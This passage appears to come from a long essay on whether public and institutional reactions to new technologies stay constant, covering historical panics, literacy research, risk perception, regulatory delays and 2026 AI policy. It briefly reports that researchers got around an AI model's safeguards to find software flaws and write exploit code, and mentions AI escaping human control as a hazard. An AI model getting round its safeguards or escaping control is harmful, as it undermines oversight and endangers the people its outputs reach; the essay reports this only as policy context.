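The small audience share doesn't settle whether many people panicked, since 2 per cent of a country of 130 million is more than two million people. The lack of casualties is better evidence. Princeton University researchers surveyed six New York hospitals six weeks later, and none had a record of anyone brought in specifically because of the broadcast. No newspaper reported a verified suicide. According to *When Historians Traffic in Fake News* (Pooley and Socolow, 2018), fewer than 50 Americans, on a generous reading, were frightened enough to run outside, and phone calls from anxious relatives may have alarmed some of them.

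The figure of a million comes from a 1940 book by the Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril. He relied on a survey that pollsters carried out six weeks after the broadcast, when sensational newspaper reports had made it famous. Its estimate of the audience was more than twice as high as any other. Cantril reasonably defended the survey by noting that it covered small communities and homes without telephones. But he also counted listeners who were "frightened", "disturbed" or "excited" as having panicked, though people can be excited by a drama without being afraid. The media historian W. Joseph Campbell says in Big Think's *Halloween's Media Myth* that most listeners were not afraid even by Cantril's own calculations. The Daily Beast reports that A. Brad Schwartz, the first scholar to read 1,400 letters that people wrote about the broadcast, found that Cantril had deliberately sought out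 frightened people and ignored data from listeners who knew it was fiction.

The alarm in 1938 was in the newspapers. Radio had taken much of their advertising during the Depression, and Pooley and Socolow think that editors used the broadcast to show advertisers and regulators that broadcasters were irresponsible. The New York Times headed its editorial "Terror by Radio". So the story does support a modest claim about societies, that people whose living depends on an old technology will speak up against a new one. If Marsigli was right, the copyists of Constantinople had the same interest. Hume would have recognised the motive in both cases, but it is economic self-interest rather than an instinctive dread of novelty.

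Losing these anecdotes does not refute the constancy claim. The paediatrician who compared young radio listeners to alcoholics did publish her study, and parents did worry. But those well-documented cases are recent and mostly American, and Orben notes that some researchers date the modern form of technology panic to the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Without the stories about Plato and the sultans, there is very little evidence that people have always reacted this way.

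### What reading changes

Collingwood argued that people in other societies must have thought differently, but he did not test any of them. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria had already tried to do so in 1931 and 1932, when he led expeditions to remote parts of Uzbekistan and Kirghizia. The state was setting up collective farms there and teaching adults to read. Luria published the full results only in the 1970s, in a book titled *Cognitive Development* in English.

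Luria's team gave villagers problems that most schoolchildren find easy. In one, the interviewer said that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there were. Villagers who could not read often declined to answer. One man said that the only bear he had seen was black, and that he couldn't talk about what he had not seen. In another, the team showed people pictures of a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log and asked which did not belong. Many refused to remove the log, because the tools would be useless without it. People who had some schooling or had worked on a collective farm were much more likely to give the expected answers.

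Luria concluded that social change had altered the way people reasoned. His interviews don't prove this, since someone who rejects a question may still be able to answer it. The man who would not guess about the bears added that a person of sixty or eighty who had seen a white bear and said so could be believed, which is sound reasoning about testimony. He seems to have treated the interviewer's premise as a stranger's report rather than accepting it for the sake of the exercise, as pupils learn to do.

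Luria also could not say what had caused the difference, because literacy, schooling and collective farming had reached the villages together. Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found a way to separate literacy from schooling among the Vai people of Liberia, which they described in *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981). The Vai have their own script, devised by one of them in the nineteenth century. In the 1970s, men usually learned it from a friend or relative and used it for letters and accounts. Others learned Arabic to study the Qur'an, or English at school. Scribner and Cole could therefore test people who could read and write but had never been to school.

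Readers of the Vai script did not, on the whole, do better than non-readers on general tests of reasoning, as they should have if writing itself transformed the mind. People who had been to school were better at explaining their answers to logical puzzles, much as Luria's schooled villagers had been. Knowing the Vai script helped with narrower skills, closely related to what people used it for. Its readers were better, for instance, at explaining a board game to someone who could not see it, which is much like writing a clear letter. Those who had memorised the Qur'an were better at recalling a list that grew by one word at a time. Evidently a technology can change how people think, but what it changes depends on how a society uses it.

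Brain scans suggest that learning to read changes the brain. In a 2010 paper in Science, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal, of whom ten had never learned to read and 22 had learned as adults. The better people read, the more strongly a region on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere responded to written words. People who had learned as adults showed much of the same change, so childhood schooling can't explain all of it. The region responded slightly less to faces in readers, which suggested that some of its capacity had shifted from faces to words. Alexis Hervais-Adelman and colleagues found no such loss when they scanned adults in northern India for a study published in 2019.

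This evidence partly supports Hume's critics. When a population learns to read, it comes to handle words differently from its ancestors and, with schooling, to answer abstract questions differently. But none of these studies measured whether readers and non-readers are equally frightened by a new machine, and people who reason differently could still feel the same alarm.

### How people treat computers

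Researchers have measured one reaction to a machine twice, a generation apart. In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University found that people follow social rules with computers, even when they deny that computers deserve such treatment. They return a computer's politeness, for example, and favour a computer that is on their "team". Nass and Byron Reeves gave an evolutionary explanation much like Shermer's. For almost all of human history, only living creatures behaved socially, so the brain responds automatically to social signals whatever their source. They believed that everyone responds this way and that experience with computers would not change it.

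The experiment that made the idea famous was about politeness. People tend to judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks them about it than when somebody else does. Nass and his colleagues had students study 20 facts on a computer and then take a test. The computer marked the test and praised its own teaching. One group of students then rated the computer on the same machine, and another group rated it on an identical machine in another room. The ratings averaged 5.6 on a ten-point index in the first group and 4.5 in the second, as if students were being polite to the computer that had taught them.

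Only ten students took part in each condition. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people in the Netherlands, following the original script. ("CASA" stands for "computers are social actors".) The average was 5.7 in both conditions. The original gap was about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology, and the new sample was big enough to have a good chance of detecting a gap a third as large.

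Heyselaar suggests that people treat a machine socially only while it is new to them. In the early 1990s, even students who used a computer every day mostly wrote text and email on it, and were not used to one that talked about its own performance. She cites other studies in which such effects faded, including one in which people who chatted with a bot for three weeks felt less intimacy with each conversation. If she is right, Reeves and Nass were wrong to think that thirty years could make no difference.

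The result has other possible explanations. With ten people in each group, the original gap may have been partly due to chance. Heyselaar also mentions that people today may assume that all computers are connected, and so may have been polite on both machines. Her numbers are consistent with this, since both of her averages are close to the original polite score and not to the blunt one. Her theory also doesn't fit some of the earlier studies well. She counts a text chatbot from 2003 among the technologies that were no longer novel, although probably few people at the time were used to talking to one.

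Later work doesn't settle which explanation is right. *One size fits all?* found that people behaved less considerately towards robots than towards humans, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots. This shows that people treat robots and humans differently, but not that their reactions have changed over time. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) still starts from people's social responses to explain how they use AI chatbots, but notes that the early experiments involved single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules. A chatbot that remembers its user and answers in fluent sentences gives far stronger social cues than a desktop computer programmed to praise its own teaching.

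If Heyselaar is right, people react socially to each new kind of machine, but their reaction to any particular machine wears off within a generation. That would be a repeating pattern like the one Orben describes, but it would be a mistake to say that people respond to computers as they always have.

### Why some hazards frighten people more

The same people, at the same time, fear some technologies more than others. For a 1978 paper, *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people in Eugene, Oregon, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their spouses. They also rated each item on nine features, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it,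 how well scientists understand it, how new it is, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

Some of the ratings tended to go together. Hazards that people thought involuntary, for example, were often ones they also thought poorly understood. Slovic described the pattern in *Perception of Risk* (1987), by which time he and his colleagues had studied 81 hazards. Two dimensions accounted for most of the variation. He called one "dread", which combines lack of control, catastrophic potential and fatal consequences. The other was how unknown a hazard is, meaning that it is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects or poorly understood by scientists. Dread was more closely related than the second dimension to how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

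Nuclear power and X-rays both expose people to radiation, but when members of the League ranked the 30 items by risk, they put nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd. Experts on risk put nuclear power 20th and X-rays seventh. The experts' rankings followed the expected number of deaths quite closely. The League members did not expect nuclear power to kill many people in an ordinary year either, but they thought a bad year could be disastrous. Even if they misjudged the odds, they were considering how bad a single year could be, which an annual average doesn't show.

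These findings fit Hume's more careful position, that the same features of a situation produce the same feelings. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that people panic about whatever is new, because newness was one feature among many, and people did not greatly fear a new technology they could control and choose for themselves. The evidence for Hume's position is limited, however. The first participants were a small group of civic-minded Americans, averaging their ratings conceals how much individuals disagreed, and there are no answers to the same questionnaire from earlier periods, such as the first years of the railways.

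An AI system that escaped human control would rate high on both of Slovic's dimensions. It would be new, poorly understood and possibly catastrophic, and nearly everybody would be exposed to the risk involuntarily. The theory predicts that people will fear such a system whether or not the danger is real, so public fear is weak evidence that AI is dangerous. But it is wrong to explain the fear as a general dislike of novelty, because a sensible person would want to know about the features that provoke it.

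### What people think of AI in 2026

Many Americans are uneasy about AI. In a poll that AP-NORC published in October 2026, 64 per cent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent said too slowly. In September, a Quinnipiac poll found that 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People can be somewhat concerned about something they think unlikely, so this does not mean that three quarters of Americans expect a catastrophe.

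In its 2026 survey of 32 countries, Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous. Some of the gap may arise because people in different countries differ in how readily they choose extreme answers on a survey scale. Even so, if alarm were simply a human reaction to novelty, it should not vary so much between regions. What people have seen technology do to their own prospects may matter more, though a survey of attitudes can't establish that.

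Opposition to nuclear power in the United States grew over time, contrary to the usual story of fading fear. In a 1994 article drawing on three decades of American polls, Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap found that most people in the mid-1970s favoured building more nuclear power stations. Support fell after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and by the early 1980s opponents outnumbered supporters. Whether or not they judged the accident correctly, people became more worried as they learned more about what could go wrong, rather than calmer with familiarity as in Grady and Castro's cycle.

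The claim that people have always reacted alike holds best for a few narrow patterns. Over the past century or so, people have repeatedly worried about what new media do to children, people whose livelihoods were at risk have repeatedly raised the alarm, and hazards seem to have been more frightening when people lacked control over them. Otherwise, reactions have differed between technologies, countries and decades. Anyone who wants to discount the fear of AI has to compare it with fears of similar hazards and then find out how often those fears were justified.

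## Whether institutions have responded alike

Public feeling about a technology would matter less if courts, regulators and legislatures dealt with its dangers regardless. Pitcher's confidence in regulated markets depends on the claim that institutions respond to new technology in the same way each time. Two well-known theories do describe a pattern in how institutions respond, but it is a pattern of adapting late.

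### Ogburn's lag and Collingridge's dilemma

In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that machines, buildings and other material things usually change first, and the laws and customs that people use to live with them change later. He called this delay cultural lag, and his best-documented example was injury at work.

When most people farmed or worked with hand tools, accidents were few and the ordinary law of negligence dealt with them well enough. A man gored by a neighbour's loose bull could sue the neighbour. Factories and railways then made serious accidents common, but a worker who sued his employer could lose if he had accepted the danger by taking the job, had been careless, or had been hurt through a fellow worker's fault. Workmen's compensation, which pays injured workers almost automatically, removed most of the need to sue. Ogburn judged that American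 industry had become dangerous enough to need it sometime between 1850 and 1870. No state had a general compensation law in force before 1910, and most industrial states had one by 1915, so the law lagged behind the need for it by about half a century.

Ogburn also estimated how many workers had died in industrial accidents. About 3.5 million American men had industrial jobs in 1870. At the 1913 rate of roughly one death per thousand workers a year, about 3,500 of them would have died that year. The same method gave 300,000 deaths between 1870 and 1910. These estimates are rough because nobody had recorded the earlier accident rates. Compensation would not have prevented all of these deaths, but Ogburn thought it would have prevented some, since employers who pay for accidents have a reason to avoid them.

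American states were slow to adopt workmen's compensation, even though they could have copied Germany, which had had it since 1884. Ogburn pointed out that most state legislatures met only every other year, and that the workers who needed the law were not the people who made it. Courts also struck down early laws in Maryland, Montana and New York.

Ogburn expected customs to lag behind material life mainly in modern times, because material life used to change too rarely for customs to fall far behind. People who cite him for the view that institutions always behave alike overlook this. He also allowed that a society with enough foresight could adapt before the change came.

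David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why waiting makes a problem harder to fix. Orben used his argument against lawmakers who want to let a panic pass. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," Collingridge wrote in 1980 (quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism*, 2018). By the time people can see the need, change has become slow and expensive. In 1900, for example, a town could easily have decided how much to build around the car, but nobody knew what smog and traffic would be like. By 1960 these problems were clear, but many people had bought houses they could reach only by driving.

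Money and politics also make technology harder to control. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, notes that groups with an interest in a technology's survival form around it and obstruct control. Collingridge's remedy was to prefer technologies and decisions that people can easily correct if they prove mistaken.

### From the first warning to a binding rule

Both theories predict delay but not its length. If institutions respond alike in every period, the time between the first credible warning about a hazard and the first binding rule should be fairly similar from case to case.

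| Hazard | First credible warning | Binding rule | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers (US) | 1817, inquiry in Philadelphia | 1838, weak inspection law; 1852, strong one | 21; 35 |
| Lead in petrol (US) | 1922, warning inside the Public Health Service | 1973, limits on lead | 51 |
| Thalidomide (US) | 1961, reports of birth defects | 1962, stricter drug law | 1 |
| CFCs | 1974, paper on the ozone layer | 1978, US ban on most spray cans; 1987, Montreal Protocol | 4; 13 |
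| Recombinant DNA (US) | 1973, letter from scientists | 1976, conditions on federal grants | 3 |

A historian could date most of these events a year or two earlier or later. Five famous cases are too few to establish a trend, but they are evidence against a constant delay, since the longest delay is about fifty times the shortest.

Steamboat boiler explosions began killing many Americans in 1816. A committee of Philadelphia's councils investigated the next year and asked for regular inspections, but the state legislature did not require them. Engineers disagreed about why boilers burst, and many congressmen doubted they had the right to interfere with private property. From 1830 the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to test the competing theories. The Institute had reported its main findings by 1837, but Congress acted only after the steamboat *Moselle*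 blew up at Cincinnati in April 1838 and killed about 150 people.

The 1838 law required an inspection of steamboat boilers every six months but did not specify how inspectors should test them or how much pressure they could safely hold. Boilers kept exploding, and in 1848 the commissioner of patents counted 233 explosions since 1816, with 2,562 deaths. The 1852 law set a maximum pressure, required a test of each boiler's strength, and created federal inspectors who licensed engineers and pilots. Deaths from explosions fell sharply afterward. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that regulation made steamboats safer, but it took two laws and thirty-five years.

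Institutions took longer to respond to lead in petrol, although the danger was easier to foresee. General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. In October 1922, before the fuel went on sale, a chemist in the US Public Health Service warned that exhaust might poison the air of busy streets. Two years later, five workers died after making the compound at a New Jersey refinery. The manufacturers suspended sales while an expert committee investigated. After about seven months, the committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer use might reveal chronic harm and asked the government to keep studying the question.

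The government left most of the research on leaded petrol to the industry. For the next four decades, the leading authority on the subject was Robert Kehoe, whom the manufacturers paid. He argued that lead was naturally present in the body and that critics had to prove harm. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as their distant ancestors. The new Environmental Protection Agency set limits on lead in petrol in 1973. By then carmakers also wanted unleaded petrol, because lead ruins catalytic converters. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 78 per cent, though manufacturers had also stopped using lead to seal food cans.

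Leaded petrol fits only half of Collingridge's dilemma, which holds that a technology's harms are hard to foresee when it is new and that the technology is hard to control later. Leaded petrol did become harder to control as cars and refineries came to depend on it. But people had known for centuries that lead is a poison, and they warned about leaded petrol when it was new and easy to stop. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) found similarly, across fourteen histories of hazards, that lack of political will seemed to delay action even more than lack of trusted information. The second volume (2013), which includes leaded petrol, also attributes delays to misplaced certainty that a product was harmless. But the agency mostly chose cases in which governments had acted too late, so its histories are better evidence of how delays happen than of how common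 they are.

Thalidomide is the opposite extreme. A West German company began selling it in 1957 as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and the company withdrew it in Germany within days of the German warning. About 10,000 affected children were born worldwide. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused since 1960 to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety.

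Kelsey could refuse to approve thalidomide only because of a law passed after an earlier disaster. In 1937 a company killed more than 100 Americans by selling an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and within a year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The 1962 law also required proof that drugs worked and explicit approval from the FDA. It passed quickly because Senator Estes Kefauver had been working on a drug bill for years. The bill was in trouble when newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962, and President Kennedy signed a version of it in October. West Germany, where thalidomide did the most harm, did not pass a full licensing law until 1976. The drug, the injuries and the scientific evidence were much the same in both countries, but West Germany took about fifteen years to pass its law, compared with about one year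 in the United States.

CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were harmless to breathe. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that the gases would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart in sunlight and destroy ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. The change was fairly easy because other propellants and pump sprays were available. Refrigeration was harder to change, and international talks moved slowly until 1985, when British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

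In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont, the largest producer, had begun to support international limits the year before and was developing substitutes. The treaty also provided for reviews of its limits as the science improved, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase the gases out entirely. This is close to what Collingridge recommended. But governments acted thirteen years after the warning, and the delay did harm. The European Environment Agency's first volume projects thousands of extra skin cancers over fifty years among children who grew up under a thinner ozone layer.

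The cases suggest that governments moved faster when the victims were visible, when a bill or an agency already existed, and when companies had something else to sell. They moved more slowly when the harm built up unseen, when companies controlled the evidence, and when lawmakers doubted their authority to act. The era doesn't explain much of the difference in delays, since Congress dealt with thalidomide while it was still ignoring lead.

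### What has changed since the steamboats

The institutions have changed, though. When the *Moselle* exploded, the federal government had no agency to monitor private industry for danger. By 1970 it had several, and such an agency can write a rule without waiting for a legislature to learn the subject. Standing officials do not always act quickly, however. The European agency dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898, when a British factory inspector gave it, but Britain did not regulate asbestos dust in factories until 1931.

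Requiring tests before sale is a bigger change, because the company has to wait for the evidence instead of the public. Critics of lead had to prove harm while the public went on breathing it, whereas drug laws keep a product off the market until the company produces evidence. This also delays useful medicines, so governments require it for only a few kinds of product, such as drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors.

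Organised science has also made it possible to act on a calculation before anyone is known to have been harmed. Molina and Rowland's warning led to a national ban within four years, although the effect they predicted was invisible and no one could identify a victim.

Scientists have even restrained themselves before anything went wrong. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and some worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. A group of them published a warning in Science in 1973. The following year, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to pause certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they complied. In February 1975, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume. They matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier work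 needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health made similar guidelines a condition of its grants, then relaxed them later as fears eased.

Asilomar is the best evidence that institutions can act before a disaster, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public money, and the biotechnology industry barely existed, so researchers lost little by stopping for a few months. A company that stops training AI models while its rivals continue could lose its business.

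Research on digital products may have fallen further behind the products themselves. Orben and the Cornell researcher J. Nathan Matias made this argument in Science in 2025, according to a University of Cambridge summary. They describe a loop in which technology companies underfund safety research and leave it to independent scientists, who lack money and access to data. Good evidence therefore arrives late, which makes it hard for governments to regulate, and companies that expect no regulation have little reason to pay for research. Matias adds that a product may change every week, so a study can be out of date before it is finished.

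Kehoe's research on lead was part of a similar problem, since companies controlled the evidence then too. But leaded petrol changed little between 1930 and 1960, so a scientist who spent ten years studying it was still studying the same thing.

Orben and Matias propose public registries where people can report harms. They also propose a lower standard of proof for starting to test a remedy, which they call minimum viable evidence. The standard would fall further if a company obstructed independent research, which would give companies a reason to share their data, as the drug laws do. A lower standard could also lead governments to test remedies for harms that don't exist, so the proposal covers trials of remedies rather than permanent bans.

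### Where AI stands on the same measure

There is no single first warning about AI from which to measure how long governments took to respond. Counting from Wiener's 1960 article would make the delay longer than the one for lead, but the AI programs of that time, such as one that played checkers, gave legislators little to regulate. Later starting points are more useful, although they make governments' responses look faster.

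| Action | Counted from | Binding date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans on certain uses of AI | Proposal, April 2021 | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | ChatGPT, November 2022 | August 2025 | 2 years 8 months |
| EU rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | Proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| US order on two Anthropic models | Company's announcement, April 2026 | June 2026, since withdrawn | About 2 months |

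The European Union's AI Act is the most extensive attempt to regulate AI so far. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration documentation requirement* dates the proposal to 21 April 2021. The law entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The technology changed while lawmakers were still writing the law. The original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers developed most of those rules after ChatGPT became popular.

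The Act's high-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The main rules for them were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards for companies to follow were not ready. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records that on 29 June governments approved a delay to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

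The same amendment banned AI practices that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. So the EU moved quickly against a harm with identifiable victims and postponed rules on a harm that is harder to see, such as a hiring program that rejects suitable applicants. Earlier governments had followed much the same pattern, acting faster on thalidomide than on lead.

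The United States has acted faster and less predictably. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding ways to break into computer systems. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The section on this framework stated that it did not authorise a mandatory licence. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thought the order laid the basis for a workable system, but regretted that companies did not have to take part.

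Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Spencer Fane's *When the models move faster than the rules* reports that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. The department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before sharing either model with any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, and gave it about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its own tests showed that weaker models could do the same things, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. The department withdrew the order less than three weeks after issuing it.

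By the measure in the first table, this was far quicker than any earlier response. It was quick because officials used existing powers. The bureau that issued the order has controlled exports of encryption tools for decades, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out. But officials had no published standard for judging whether a model was too dangerous, and an order to one company doesn't give other companies a rule to follow. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, took the episode as further evidence that the country needs a more stable system of regulation.

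On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July officials approved a wider launch. Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme was now voluntary "in name only". He accepted that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate, but feared that a president could use secret rules to favour allies and punish critics. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) noted that the administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

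The Congress that takes office in January 2027 may try to replace this arrangement with law. According to *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan plans a bill requiring independent experts to test leading models against safety standards. Another bill would make clear that companies can be liable when their AI systems act harmfully, giving them the same incentive that Ogburn saw in workmen's compensation. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* describes two existing bills, one requiring independent audits and security tests and the other requiring the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents.

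Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules for AI, and Congress would need two thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. The *Moselle* and thalidomide disasters built support for regulation in earlier Congresses.

### Whether the old delays are still affordable

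Institutions responded slowly to steam and chemicals, in a period when, by Ogburn's estimate, 300,000 workers died. Those delays were tolerable only in the sense that the societies involved survived them and eventually wrote better laws, so they are weak evidence that institutions can cope with AI slowly too.

Lawmakers could write better steam boiler laws partly because the technology stayed roughly the same while they learned. The Franklin Institute's findings about boilers were still useful in 1852, fifteen years after it reported them. AI is changing faster. If the four-month doubling on METR's chart of task length continued for the two years that a quick law might take, models would be handling tasks 64 times as long when the law passed as when drafting began. Longer tasks aren't necessarily more dangerous, and the rate may not last. Still, lawmakers would be foolish to write detailed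 rules around what a model can do today. Rules that require companies to test each new model before release would stay useful for longer.

Many harms depend on how quickly organisations adopt AI, which is slower than the pace at which AI develops. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slow adoption is, a European rule on lending software that takes effect in 2027 could still come before most of the damage, though it will do little for people whom the software wrongly refuses a loan before then. People have lived through similar delays before.

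The argument doesn't cover an attacker who uses a new model on the day of its release, or an AI system that escapes human control. For these dangers, a rule has to exist before the first serious accident. Most of the laws in the table came after people had died. The exceptions are the first ban on CFCs and the guidelines on recombinant DNA. They show that acting early is possible, but it has depended on cheap substitutes or on researchers who could pause their work without losing much.

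Governments may also lose the ability to act late. The Commerce Department could take two models off the market in an afternoon because they ran on computers that Anthropic controlled, but it could not have recalled a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. This is a severe form of Collingridge's dilemma, because control would become impossible, not just expensive, possibly within hours of a release.

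A legislature can prepare for this by creating powers before it needs them. Conner suggests letting the executive restrict a model temporarily if it discloses its reasons and courts can review the decision. Bills like that may well fail in 2027, but the work need not be wasted. Kefauver's drug bill passed within three months of the newspaper reports about thalidomide because he had already spent years on it. An AI bill that fails next year could become law just as quickly after an accident, if the country can recover from it.

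## How often earlier warnings proved right

A legislature that acts before the first accident has only warnings to go on, so it has to decide how far to trust them. Researchers have counted warnings about hazards to health and the environment, and in those fields the counts are evidence against the claim that past fears of technology were mostly wrong. People who make the "nothing is new" argument would use that claim to justify putting little trust in warnings, but they usually support it with a few funny examples and no count.

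### Thirty-one American health warnings

Edward Lawless's *Technology and Social Shock* (1977) collects case histories of technologies that had alarmed the American public. The Syracuse University sociologist Allan Mazur returned to this collection for his 2004 book *True Warnings and False Alarms*. He took 31 cases from between 1948 and 1971 in which someone had warned of a danger to health, and asked which warnings had proved right. He chose old cases because decades of research since Lawless wrote had changed the verdict on many of them. *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004), the notice for Mazur's talk at the research institute Resources for the Future, mentions asbestos, thalidomide, X-rays, oral contraceptives and mercury pollution.

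Mazur judged 18 of the warnings true and 13 false, so about 58 per cent were right. He also looked for signs that a newspaper reader could have used at the time to judge a warning. The clearest was its source. When scientists at a recognised institution reported a danger in the course of ordinary research, they were right more than twice as often as government officials or citizens' groups. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared when the news wasn't already full of other health threats.

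Resources' review of the book, *True Warnings and False Alarms*, reports that Mazur found warnings hyped by journalists or campaigners were as likely to be true as those that got routine treatment. Boran's point that media coverage drives public fear, whatever the real risk, is therefore no reason to think that a heavily publicized warning is false.

These signs can mislead. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), which warned about the insecticide DDT, fails both tests. Carson had scientific training but wrote as a journalist and citizen. Her readers had just lived through the thalidomide disaster and a scare over weedkiller on cranberries, which Mazur counts as a false alarm. Yet DDT did harm wildlife, as she said. The reviewer compares Mazur's rules to a bookmaker's odds, which are a poor guide to any single race.

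The 58 per cent figure is rough. Even if the 31 cases were a random sample of all such warnings, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 41 to 74 per cent. But Lawless picked warnings that had become public controversies, so the sample wasn't random, and Mazur had to rule on disputes in which experts still disagreed. Mazur's count is good evidence that it's wrong to call nearly all such fears baseless, but it can't show whether slightly more or slightly less than half were baseless.

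### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's histories were nearly all about governments that had ignored a danger, and critics complained that governments also regulate dangers that don't exist. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the agency's 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for examples of this. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a handful of books.

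They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they set at 67 per cent, that the activity did not pose that risk. For that evidence they used reviews by international scientific panels, then by national panels if there was no recent international review, and journal articles if there was neither. They usually did not call a case a false alarm when the experts disagreed.

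| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

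The costliest of the four genuine false alarms was about swine flu. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford decided to vaccinate all 200 million Americans and set aside $135 million for the vaccine. About 40 million people were vaccinated, some died because of the programme, and the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the virus spread, but the committee never properly discussed this. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was defensible, because every earlier new strain had caused a major epidemic.

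The United States required a warning label on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, from 1977 because it gave rats bladder cancer. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism doesn't operate in people. American regulators also held back food irradiation, which kills germs with radiation, after animal studies suggested harm. A World Health Organization review in 1981 established a general consensus that it was safe. In the fourth case, the Department of Agriculture had extra maize planted in 1971 because it expected a fungus, Southern corn leaf blight, to devastate the harvest again. The blight came back but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed. Only saccharin and irradiation were fears of a technology, since the other two of the four cases were fears of a disease.

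The figure of four out of 88 depends heavily on the rules for counting. The two researchers had first published it with a colleague in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), and the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox replied in the same journal with *Regulatory False Positives* (2007). Cox thought the count was an excellent idea but badly done. He complained that it treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. It also treated dioxin as a real risk partly on the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil. Cox argued that, by such standards, even a risk that doesn't exist could count as real.

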